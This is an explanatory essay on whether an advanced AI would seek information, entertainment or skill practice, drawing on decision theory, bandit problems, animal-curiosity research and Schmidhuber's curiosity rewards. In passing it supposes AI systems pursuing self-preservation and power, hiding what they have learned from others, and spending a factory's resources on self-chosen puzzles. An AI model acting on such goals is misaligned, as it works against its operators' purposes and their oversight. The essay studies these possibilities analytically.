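# Curiosity, information-gathering and skill practice as goals of an advanced AI

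## What it means for an AI to seek information, entertainment or practice

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often try to predict what such a system would do without knowing its exact goals. They usually predict that it would protect its own survival and collect money, materials and computing power, because these help with almost any task. A less familiar proposal is that it would put much of its effort into gathering information, seeking entertainment and practising skills.

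Suppose the owners of a factory ask the AI that runs it for more output. The AI could first earn money, perhaps from a side contract, to buy better machines. It could attach sensors to the production line and spend a week finding out where work piles up. Or it could practice scheduling in thousands of simulated factory runs before changing anything in the real one. Each of these delays the actual job, but might still leave the factory producing more by the end of the year than if the AI had started rearranging machines on the first day. More oddly, the AI might invent and solve puzzles about conveyor belts because solving puzzles is stimulating.

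The people around the factory would notice the difference. An AI that wants money will compete for customers and credit. One that wants measurements will ask for access to records and cameras, and maybe for permission to experiment on the running line. One that wants practice will use computing time to raise its score in the simulator, which helps the real factory only as far as the simulator resembles it. One that wants puzzles to solve would pursue whatever supplies good puzzles, which may have little to do with output.

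Here, saying that a system "wants" a result means that its choices reliably steer towards that result, and implies nothing about feelings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for a similar reason in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but this doesn't mean they feel an urge to do it.

### Choosing by expected utility

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a simple model of how the factory AI might decide. The AI gives each possible result of an action a score, called its utility, based on how much it wants that result. It multiplies each result's utility by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest expected utility.

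*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a chapter of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a mind that might care about 200 unrelated things, which it adds up into one score. When an action turns out worse than the mind expected, it revises its predictions and plans without any painful feeling. The chapter uses this mind to illustrate how differently from a human a mind could work, and does not predict that the first superintelligence will be like this.

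Gathering information can have a higher expected utility than earning money, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one machine is holding up the whole production line. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the press and a 40% chance that it is the oven, and it can afford to replace only one. Replacing the right machine would add 20 crates a day, and replacing the wrong one would add none. If the AI cares only about crates, replacing the press at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 20 = 12. Measuring for a week first would identify the machine at fault but lose the equivalent of 3 crates a day, giving 20 − 3 = 17. Earning enough to replace both machines would also guarantee the 20 crates, but the delay would lose the equivalent of 6 crates a day, giving 20 − 6 = 14.

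So this AI chooses to take the measurement, even though its calculation placed no value on knowledge for its own sake. It expects 20 crates a day with the measurement and 12 without, so the measurement is worth 8 crates a day, ignoring the resources used to measure. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information, meaning how much better an agent expects to do if it can decide after learning something.

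The result is fragile, though. If measuring took 7 crates instead of 3, seeking money would be better, 14 to 13. If the AI had been 95% sure about the press from the start, it would have skipped both and bought a new press, with an expected value of 19. Whether an AI would seek information instead of money depends on prices and on how much it already knows, so no general argument about intelligence can settle it.

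### Final, instrumental and convergent goals

Crates are this AI's final goal: it wants them for their own sake. (Many authors call this a "terminal goal".) The sensor readings are an instrumental goal, which the AI pursues because it helps with another goal. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, illustrates the difference with a donor who supports a charity to make people better off and would stop giving on finding out that the money did no good. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, argues more generally that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals, unlike final goals, last only as long as they are useful.

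Convergent instrumental goals are those that serve many different purposes. Bostrom argues that achieving such a goal raises an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. The supplement gives the example of three AIs: one wants to calculate digits of pi, one wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one wants its reward button to stay pushed. Their final goals have nothing in common, yet all three could use factories to build computers, diamond presses or walls around the button.

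AISafety.info lists information as a resource alongside money and influence, and Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to other goals. Among other qualifications, he notes that knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. His example of where this can lead is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

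A further difficulty is clearer in work on power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, put the convergence argument into formal decision theory. He concluded that the claim about power holds at least some truth but may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. (He found that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.) Information looks at least as hard to rank. The pi-calculating AI and the factory AI could both spend the same thousand dollars, but a reading from the oven is almost useless to the pi-calculating AI, so both may gather information while valuing almost none of the same facts.

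### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal has no single founding text. Parts of it appear in decision theory, the study of animal behaviour, machine learning and arguments about AI risk, usually as passing remarks. Bostrom's claim about information, for example, takes up one sentence and a footnote.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) builds on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of keeping an agent's predictions in line with what it observes. The paper defines an agent partly by "curiosity", which pushes it into the unknown, and "empowerment", which pushes it to keep many future states within reach. It then goes through familiar instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, better technology and self-improvement, and reports finding none that these two pressures cannot describe.

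That is weaker than it sounds. The match is only in the descriptions, and the paper acknowledges that other instrumental goals might not fit. Empowerment is also a very broad category. Money keeps many future states within reach, so the factory AI that tries to earn some counts as seeking empowerment, which means the category includes the tangible goals too. The paper's "curiosity" also doesn't distinguish an agent that explores because exploring is useful from one that would explore anyway.

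*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) starts instead from agents that value learning as an end, and argues that they would need greater capability. A curious agent may benefit from seeing more, doing more, delegating more, and coordinating with others and with tools. The authors expect such agents to arrive at mathematics and physics, as the most compact descriptions of what they observe. If that is right, an AI with no interest in wealth could still end up wanting laboratories and computers as a means to knowledge.

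### Three goals, each a means or an end

The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for itself, a drive that evolution used to produce useful behaviour, and the behaviour itself. An AI that achieves difficult things probably needs the behaviour, since it has to notice what surprises it and investigate until it finds an explanation. It does not follow that the AI will have the pleasure or the drive.

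Information-seeking is behaviour that gathers information for any reason, while curiosity is valuing learning or discovery for its own sake. Research on animals draws a similar line. *To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, counts information-seeking as instrumental when it makes goal-directed action more efficient, as when an animal gives up a reward now to learn something that will bring larger rewards later. The review contrasts this with cases in which the animal seems to value the information itself. Definitions of curiosity vary, however, and *Metacognition of curiosity*, a study of how well people know their own curiosity, defines it as a desire for information that brings no *immediate* tangible benefit such as money or food, which leaves room for a later benefit.

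Practice is exercising a skill in order to perform better later. A factory AI that rehearses on simulations does this as a means to doing its job better. An agent could also want skill as an end, and might then keep rehearsing the settings of a machine that has been scrapped.

The essay *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* considers why kittens play and whether AIs would need similar practice. A cat has to learn to pounce while young, because an adult that tripped over its own paws while hunting would starve. Every kitten starts almost from nothing, since nobody can copy a trained adult brain into it. The maker of a robot cat, however, can copy a trained network into each new body, and the network adapts to that body within seconds or minutes. This is a good argument against practice by every individual AI, but a weaker one against practice as such, because the network got its skill from earlier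 training on many varied simulated bodies. That training is a kind of rehearsal done once for all the copies, much as one factory AI might practise for a thousand factories.

Entertainment is activity that an agent values for its stimulation rather than for any later use. The closest idea in psychology may be relief from boredom. According to *Boredom and curiosity*, people get bored when their surroundings offer little information, and they then look for any richer source, whereas curiosity leads them to look for whatever would fill a specific gap in their knowledge. An AI that sought entertainment would resemble the bored person. It would have no particular reason to prefer truth to fiction, so an AI running a dull factory might pay more attention to a well-made fictional one.

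Entertainment is harder to see as a means to other goals than information or practice. A measurement settles a decision and rehearsal improves a skill, but how amusement would raise output needs further explanation. A break refreshes a worker because human brains tire, and software has no obvious counterpart to this. A kitten's play has later benefits because it is practice, and enjoyment motivates the kitten to play. A restless mind looking for a change of scene may find something useful, but the benefit then comes from the information. In the last two cases, an agent that can work out the benefit and act on it directly doesn't need the amusement.

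A curiosity drive might persist through training. One reader of *A mind needn't be curious* replied that a superintelligence may well be able to behave curiously by planning, but that something has to make it that capable first. A built-in curiosity drive gives a learning system extra reward signals, so it can improve its models and abilities through free play. This reader therefore expects powerful AIs to have such drives by default. The trained system could then value novelty for its own sake, even though its developers had used that drive as a means to train it.

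### Where each agent stops

The two kinds of agent can behave alike for a long time, but they act differently once the information stops being useful. Suppose the sensors have shown that the press was at fault and the AI has replaced it. The oven's temperature still wobbles on Tuesdays for unknown reasons, but this doesn't affect anything the factory produces. An AI that wants information only as a means has no reason to investigate, since, as Bostrom notes, information that will never affect any decision has no value to such an agent. A curious AI would investigate, and would give up some crates to do so.

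The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an extreme version of the first kind of agent, a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. It might use up a whole galaxy over a million years trying every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice. Anyone watching would think it had an insatiable appetite for novelty. But once the expected gain from trying another recipe became infinitesimal, it would switch all at once to the best cheesecake it had found and eat only that one until the end of time.

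People often want information they cannot use. *Real or bogus* reports an experiment in which a lottery determined each participant's payoff, and 55% of participants were willing to pay to learn which lottery it had been, although the answer was of no use to them. Participants who showed more of this curiosity tended to do worse on a quiz about computer security.

Applying the test to a machine is harder. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them, because there is always a tiny chance of a mistake. If it has nothing better to do and checking has no downside, it never stops. Persistence alone is therefore poor evidence of curiosity, and what the agent investigates may be better evidence. *Artificial Agency Program* describes a curious agent as drawn to patterns that it can still get better at predicting, which excludes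 both random and trivial ones. Such an agent would soon stop recounting the paperclips, because it could no longer get better at predicting the result.

The other problem is that useless information is hard to recognise in advance. A calculating agent could learn from experience that odd things sometimes turn out to matter, and so look into them whenever that takes little effort. It would then investigate the Tuesday wobble after all. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* makes the same point about an optimal learner, which may look curious to a naive observer while placing no intrinsic value on information. Psychologists have this problem with people too. *Counterfactual curiosity*, a review of why people want to know what would have happened had they chosen differently, notes that such knowledge may help when they face a similar choice again.

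A fair test has to rule out that later use and require the AI to give up something it values for the answer. One way is to tell the factory AI, credibly, that it will make no further decisions after today and that no other system will inherit what it learns, then offer to explain the wobble in exchange for a few crates.

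## When information is worth its cost, 1950s to 1970s

The factory AI valued its week of measuring at 8 crates a day. Statisticians, engineers and philosophers worked out the general form of that calculation between the 1950s and the 1970s. They mostly had problems other than intelligent machines in mind, such as what a firm should pay for a survey or how long doctors should keep testing a new drug.

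### What a test is worth

Suppose a risky option yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a safe option always yields 50. An agent that must choose without learning more takes the risky option, which has an expected utility of 60. Gross's *Value of Information* explains perfect information to engineering students by describing a clairvoyant who is always right. An agent that could consult the clairvoyant first would take the risky option when it was going to yield 100 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 here, and no real test of the risky option can be worth more.

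Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the risky option is going to pay. The probability of a favourable result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After a favourable result, the chance that the risky option pays is 0.48 / 0.56, or about 86%, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After an unfavourable result the chance is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%, so the risky option is worth only 27 and the agent takes the safe 50. The average over both results is 0.56 × 86 + 0.44 × 50, which comes to 70, so the agent should pay up to 10 for this test.

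If the safe option is worth only 20, the same test has no value. An unfavourable result lowers the risky option's value to 27, which is still more than 20, so the agent takes the risky option whatever the result.

| Safe option pays | Best blind choice | Choice after the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 74.4 | 14.4 |
| 80 | 80 | 83.2 | 3.2 |
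| 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The test is worth most when the two options look equally good beforehand, and nothing when one of them is so far ahead that no result could change the choice. In general:

value of information = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *e* runs over the possible results, *a* over the possible actions, and E[U(a) | e] is the expected utility of an action after a given result. The first part is the average value of choosing after the result, and the second is the value of choosing now. (In Bostrom's case of information that never affects a decision, the two are equal.)

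The engineer Ronald Howard applied this way of pricing information to business decisions in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost or its rivals' bids. Suppose its cost could be anything from nothing to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anything from nothing to $2 million, with every figure in each range equally likely. Learning the lowest rival bid in advance is worth about $281,000, because the company can bid just under it. Learning its own cost is worth only about $10,000. The company would therefore gain much more from investigating rival bids than from studying its own cost, even though it is uncertain about both.

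Howard objected to measures of information that depend only on probabilities and not on what is at stake. A decade earlier the statistician Lindley had proposed one for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. His measure, taken from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, is the expected reduction in uncertainty from an experiment. By this measure the 80% test supplies about 0.27 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The figure is the same whether the safe option pays 50 or 20. An agent that wants knowledge as an end might choose its experiments by something like Lindley's measure, and would still want the test when the safe option pays 20.

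### Whether one test can be better for everyone

The value of a test depends on the options and payoffs, but some tests are better than others for any agent. Anyone with the 80% test can turn it into a 70% test by reversing its result at random one time in six, so the 80% test must be at least as useful for every decision. The converse also holds. If one test is at least as useful as another for every decision, then adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof of this result and extended it to tests with infinitely many possible outcomes.

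Many pairs of tests fail this condition. For example, a strict test might reject every dud but also half of the options that would have paid, while a lenient test passes every option that would have paid but also half of the duds. With the safe option at 50, the lenient test is worth 10 and the strict test 5. With the safe option at 80, the lenient test is worth nothing and the strict test 6. Blackwell noted that when a question has only two possible answers, the comparison depends on these two error rates, and here each test has the lower rate for one kind of error.

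So agents with different goals can disagree about which of two instruments is more informative, even if they start with the same beliefs and face the same prices. Tarsney found something similar with rankings of power.

### Why free information does not hurt an ideal agent

A test that is right 80% of the time will sometimes lead an agent to give up an option that would have turned out well. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that an ideal agent should still take any such test that costs nothing. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse might know only that the champion jockey will ride it, or might know a great deal more. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each body of evidence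 gives Eclipse a probability of winning that is correct relative to that evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, anyone would rather bet on the probability that rests on more evidence.

Good answered that an agent does at least as well on average if it gets the information before choosing. Suppose A is the action it would choose without the information. After seeing a result, the agent can still choose A, and it will switch only if another action now has a higher expected utility. So whatever the result, its choice has at least as high an expected utility as A under its new beliefs. Bayes' rule makes the new beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, average out to the old ones, so the expected utility of A averages out to its original value. The agent's informed choices must therefore average at least as much, and they average more unless one action remains best after every result.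 The algebraic proof relies on the fact that adding up the highest number in each column of a table gives at least as much as the highest row total.

Others had found versions of this result before Good, and Torsell traces several. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931, for a person making a series of bets. The earliest known version is by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose proof was published only sixty years after his death, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990). Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reproduces Ramsey's drawing of the idea, a curve that shows how well the agent can expect to do at each probability.

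For the example above, the curve is flat at 50 while the risky option has less than an even chance of paying, because the agent takes the safe option. It then rises in a straight line to 100. The agent starts at a probability of 0.6, where the curve's height is 60. The test will move the probability to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the curve's height averages 70 after the test. The gain of 10 comes from the bend in the curve. If the safe option pays 20, the bend is at a probability of 0.2, so both results fall on the same straight stretch and the average stays at 60. Curves of this kind can bend upwards but never downwards, so the average after learning cannot fall below the starting point. Pruss (2025) shows that the same curves express Blackwell's ranking, in which one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone if it gives at least as high an average on every curve of this shape.

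### Where the theorem fails

Wheeler says it is lore among Bayesians, who model learning with Bayes' rule, that nobody should turn down free information and that every apparent exception hides a cost of learning. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an essay from 2021, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. The dispute is partly about what "free" means, but anyone trying to predict an agent's behaviour can set that question aside and ask when the agent would refuse to learn something.

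The most common reason to act without gathering information is its cost. If the 80% test costs 11, the agent should choose without it. Some tests also use up what they are testing, as in Skyrms's example from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and when it comes he is sure the match is dry because he lit it shortly before to check. Skyrms also points out that even if observations were free, an agent that always had another one available, and always took it before acting, would never act.

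Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $9,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth $1,000 and $2,000. If neither knows which it is, they can agree on $5,500. An owner who secretly inspects the car first will keep it if it is sound and sell it for $5,500 if it is faulty, gaining $1,750 on average. But if the buyer sees the owner inspect the car and doesn't learn the result, he knows that the owner would sell a sound car only for $9,000 or more, which is too much to risk on a car that may be faulty. He will therefore pay only the price of a faulty one, perhaps $1,500. The owner's average falls to $5,250, which is $250 less than if he had stayed ignorant. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* makes the general point that information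 acquired in public can have a negative value. An AI that dealt with people or other AIs would sometimes have reason to avoid learning things, and quite often have reason to hide that it had learned them.

An agent may also prefer ignorance for its own sake, as when someone who wants to enjoy a mystery novel refuses a free summary of the ending. Good's proof excludes such preferences because it assumes that an outcome's value to the agent doesn't depend on what the agent knows. This assumption also excludes curiosity, so the formula would undervalue a test that a curious agent wanted for its own sake.

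The theorem also assumes that the agent will handle the new evidence properly and expects to. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is offered an experiment but is sure that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The prisoner should decline the experiment. Ulysses had the same problem with the sirens, whose song would convince him that the rocks were safe, so he made sure that he could not act on what he heard. Neither man trusts his own future beliefs. If an agent that did trust them were told only that it would end up 90% sure of something, it should already be 90% sure of it. Ulysses should not become surer that the rocks are safe on learning that he will believe it, because he knows that the song would cause the belief.

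Apart from this trust, Good's result depends surprisingly little on how beliefs change. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a colour in poor light. Skyrms went further and showed that it needs hardly any other assumption about the learning process.

The last exception applies to agents that follow evidential decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world, even if the action does not cause what it is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a tester offers either a closed box alone or the closed box together with a visible $1,000. She has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and she is usually right. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside first. An evidential agent would refuse, because it knows that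 after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds for agents that consider only what their actions cause.

### Learning by choosing

So far the agent has learned before acting, but often the only way to find out about an option is to choose it. Mathematicians call this the bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and can play only one at a time, so each choice affects both what the player wins and what they learn. Exploration means trying a machine with an uncertain payout to learn about it, giving up some expected winnings now. Exploitation means playing the machine that looks best so far.

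Each round, a player chooses between a familiar machine that always pays 50 and a new one that has a 30% chance of paying 100 every time and a 70% chance of never paying. One pull of the new machine reveals which kind it is. The game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts ten rounds on average. Playing only the familiar machine earns an average of 500. If the player tries the new machine first, the average is 1,000 if it pays and 450 if it doesn't, because one round is wasted before switching back. Weighted by their chances, these average 615, so the player should try the new machine, even though the first pull pays only 30 on average.

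If the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round, the same experiment would be worth 95, while playing it safe would be worth 100. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to be able to use what it finds.

The mathematician John Gittins found a way to choose which of many machines to play without considering every combination of their states. Ten machines with a hundred possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations. In Gittins's method, each machine gets a number, now called its Gittins index, which depends on that machine alone, and the best policy is always to play the machine with the highest index. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (2021) credits the proof to Gittins and Jones in 1974 and to Gittins in 1979. In the 1979 paper, Gittins applied the method to clinical trials, scheduling and search problems.

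The index is the guaranteed payment per round that would leave the player indifferent between taking it for the rest of the game and trying the machine with the option of switching to the payment at any time. For the new machine above, the index is about 81. A player should try it rather than a machine that reliably pays 80, because the player can drop a dud after one round but keep playing a winner. If the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, the index drops to 46, and in a game of a single round it is just the average payout, 30. *Gittins Allocation Indices* describes the index as combining the expected payoff of an action with the value of the information it would bring. The method works because a machine does not change while nobody plays it. Putting it off only delays its payouts, so the player can choose whichever machine offers the best rate of return now and leave the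 others for later.

The player usually explores early because it knows least then. Each further pull changes its beliefs less, so the part of the index that reflects the value of learning shrinks. An agent following this rule tries unfamiliar things and stops exploring them once it has learned enough, which is why some writers expect this kind of calculation to replace curiosity in an advanced AI.

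It can also stop exploring too soon. Suppose now that the familiar machine pays 60 and that the new one is equally likely to be good, paying 100 on 80% of pulls, or bad, paying 100 on 20% of them. The chance of the game ending is again 10% per round. The best policy starts with the new machine. If the first pull pays nothing, the chance that the machine is good drops from 50% to 20%, and the player should go back to the familiar machine for good. The player already knows what the familiar machine pays and can learn about the new one only by playing it, so nothing that happens later would give the player a reason to switch back. If the game went on for long enough, a player following this policy would abandon a good machine one time in four. The player would then earn 60 a round instead of an average of 80, even though the decision was correct given what the player knew, because further testing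 would have cost more than it could be expected to gain.

El Karoui and Karatzas (1993), in *General Gittins index processes in discrete time*, proved the result for machines whose behaviour depends on their whole history, but some of its conditions are hard to drop. The index method requires the future to count for less at a steady rate, as it does when every round has the same chance of being the last. It also requires machines to stay the same while they are not being played. Real options change while they are not in use; a supplier hires better staff, or an oven is repaired. An agent that knows this has a practical reason to recheck them occasionally, even if it has no liking for novelty.

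## Curiosity and play as rewards in animals and early machines, 1950 to 2010

A rat can't calculate a Gittins index, but it may still explore about as much as it would by following one, if rats that liked unfamiliar places found more food and left more offspring than rats that didn't. Exploring helped those ancestors find food, but their descendants may like new places for their own sake and explore them even after a full meal. A process such as natural selection can turn a means into an end in this way, because it keeps individuals that want the useful thing whether or not they know why it is useful.

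An animal can also learn to want new things during its lifetime. A rat that hears a click before every meal will start to work for the click. Psychologists call food a primary reward, because its appeal is inborn, and the click a secondary reward, because its appeal comes from predicting food. If the food stops coming, the click soon loses its appeal.

The American psychologist Clark Hull, whose theory dominated the field in the 1930s and 1940s, held that animals acted only to relieve bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and pain, or to get things they had learned to associate with that relief. Curiosity would then have to be learned through the same kind of association.

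### Monkeys that solved puzzles for nothing

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow and two colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys repeatedly opened a mechanical puzzle placed in their cages, although doing so brought no food or other reward. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged fastening. Within two weeks the monkeys were quick and accurate. When the experimenters later hid food in the puzzle, the monkeys got worse at opening it.

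Harlow proposed that monkeys have an inborn drive to manipulate things. According to *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, the term "intrinsically motivated" seems to have first appeared in another of his papers from 1950, about monkeys that worked for hours on complicated puzzles.

The puzzles alone could not refute Hull, because monkeys use their hands to get food, so handling objects might have become a secondary reward. But Singh and colleagues describe evidence that exploration, at least, is not a secondary reward. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with being fed. The chance to explore also keeps its appeal when no food follows. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. These rats gave something up for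 novelty, as a fair test of curiosity requires, but they could not know that what they found would never be useful.

Robert White, a psychologist at Harvard, gathered such findings in *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959). He argued that exploration, manipulation and play all express one motive, which he called effectance. This is an urge to have effects on one's surroundings and so become competent at dealing with them. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* contrasts this idea with the psychoanalytic theory of the time, which emphasized sex and aggression. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find an earlier version of the idea in the work of Robert Woodworth, who in 1918 described exploring as part of people's native equipment and wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause".

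Daniel Berlyne, another psychologist, put more emphasis on uncertainty. He argued that new, complex or surprising things make an animal uncertain, which is uncomfortable, and that investigating them relieves the discomfort. Berlyne kept Hull's idea that animals act to reduce a drive, but the drive no longer had to come from a bodily need. He called this kind of investigation "specific exploration" and distinguished it from "diversive exploration", a bored animal's search for any stimulation.

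A factory AI with Berlyne's motive might be content with more cameras, as long as they helped it answer its questions, while one with White's motive would want to work the controls.

### Whether play is practice

The philosopher Karl Groos gave the best-known explanation of play in *The Play of Animals*, published in German in 1896. He argued that young animals inherit only rough versions of the skills they will need and perfect them by playing. Herbert Spencer had earlier suggested that well-fed young animals play because they have spare energy. In 2001, Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed a version of the practice theory in which play prepares animals for accidents. Playing animals often put themselves off balance or at a disadvantage, and so learn to recover from a fall or a fright.

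Play looks like practice. Kittens stalk and pounce, and young animals do most of the playing. Play also uses energy and exposes them to injury and predators, so we would expect it to have some offsetting benefit. In field studies, young Belding's ground squirrels that played more improved more in tests of coordination, and brown bear cubs in Alaska that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a strong, healthy cub might both play more and live longer.

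Direct tests have given less support to Groos's idea that play is practice. Tim Caro found that kittens raised with toys became no better at catching prey than kittens raised without them. Lynda Sharpe followed wild meerkats and found that those that play-fought more as pups were no more likely to win serious fights later. The idea that play trains animals for accidents may be compatible with both results, because it doesn't predict an improvement in any one skill, but this also makes it harder to refute. It is plausible that play evolved as practice, but the evidence is weaker than it seems when watching a kitten pounce on a ball of string.

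### A program rewarded for surprise

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began building a similar motive into programs around 1990. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Some of these programs also had a world model, a part that learned to predict what the program would observe next. Programmers usually trained the world model by having the program act at random, which wasted time on things that the model already predicted well or would never learn to predict.

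Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described a program that looks for its own lessons. Besides the world model it has a controller, which chooses actions, and a confidence module, which estimates how wrong the world model's next prediction will be. At each step the program does the following:

1. The controller usually chooses the action it rates highest in the current situation, and occasionally chooses one at random.
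2. The world model predicts the result. The program acts, observes what really happens, and adjusts the world model to reduce its error.
3. The confidence module revises its estimate of the world model's error in that kind of situation.
4. The program calculates a curiosity reward, and adds any reward for an outside task.
5. The controller changes its rating of the action, using the reward and its rating of the situation that the action led to.

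The controller maximises the sum of all future curiosity rewards, with later ones counting for less, so it can learn to cross a dull area to reach an interesting one.

In his first version, from 1990, the reward was proportional to the world model's error. In the simplest case, where the program observes a single number,

error reward = (what happened − what the model predicted)²

Schmidhuber expected the model to improve wherever its error was high. The controller would then get bored with what the model had mastered and move on. But a high error doesn't always mean that there is something to learn. The 1991 version therefore pays for improvement:

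improvement reward = estimated error before learning − estimated error after learning

Suppose the program can watch one of three lights, recorded as 1 when on and 0 when off. The first is on or off at random. The second is always on, and the program already knows this. The third alternates between on and off, and the program has yet to discover the pattern. For the random light, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 every time. For the alternating light, the model also starts with an error of 0.25, but suppose that each look halves it. If the confidence module estimates these errors correctly, a hundred looks at each light pay:

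| Light | Error reward | Improvement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 0 |
| Always on, already known | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, not yet learned | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A program rewarded for prediction error would watch the random light forever. A program rewarded for reducing that error would watch the alternating light until it had learned the pattern and then leave, because its total reward there cannot exceed its initial error. It would gain nothing by forgetting the pattern and relearning it, because the reward is negative when the estimated error rises.

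The confidence module also has to learn, so the random light might produce a little reward at first. If the module initially estimated the error at 1, the program would gain a total reward of 0.75 as the estimate fell to 0.25. If the initial estimate were 0, the program would lose 0.25 as the estimate rose. In both cases, the reward would stop changing the total once the estimate settled at 0.25.

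Schmidhuber described a second design without the confidence module. It learns to predict how the world model's output will change as the model learns, and bases the reward on the size of the expected change. The random light is about as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so the expected change is close to zero.

He tested the 1991 program in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions to the program's actions followed a rule and others were random. The program's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. He compared the program only with random exploration, so the result doesn't show how much better improvement reward is than error reward.

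### Fun as compression

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea to beauty, science and jokes. Here the program tries to compress the record of everything it has observed and done, much as software shrinks a file by exploiting its regularities. Its reward is the number of bits saved:

compression reward = bits needed by the old model − bits needed by the new model

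Both models have to encode the same record. A string of 1,000 alternating ones and zeros takes 1,000 bits to store digit by digit, but a program that discovers the pattern might need only 50, and it would receive a one-time reward of 950 bits. A thousand random digits give no reward, and neither does a string that the program has already compressed. For the same reason, an agent with a camera would soon stop getting reward from either a dark room or a screen full of static.

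Whether data is boring depends on the program learning from it. The digits of pi look random to a program that checks only how often each digit follows another, but a short formula generates all of them, so a program able to search for formulas could earn a large reward. The program also has to predict where it will learn something before it looks. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates this with a room of boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. An agent can learn to open the next red box without having seen what is inside.

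Schmidhuber thinks that people's enjoyment of art and humour works the same way. A listener tires of a song after hearing it ten times in a row, but may also dislike one whose rhythm and harmony are completely unfamiliar. The best song is somewhere in between, with something new that the listener can quickly pick up. He noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling three balls, and later saw the same grin on his daughter when she first managed to stand.

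This is an appealing theory of fun, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. He suggests testing it by asking people to predict sequences of events and rate their enjoyment, to see whether enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. He also excludes many pleasures from the theory, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song someone loves because it reminds them of a first kiss.

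If he is right, an AI built this way would need a steady supply of patterns that it could learn but had not yet learned. It could find them in the world, look for new regularities in what it had already recorded, or make its own, as artists do. In a system from 1997, two programs bet against each other on the results of experiments that they invented, and reward passed from the loser to the winner. Each could gain reward only from something the other had not yet worked out, which somewhat resembles later training by self-play. A factory AI with this reward might well invent puzzles about conveyor belts, and solving them would improve its model of something, though not necessarily of the factory.

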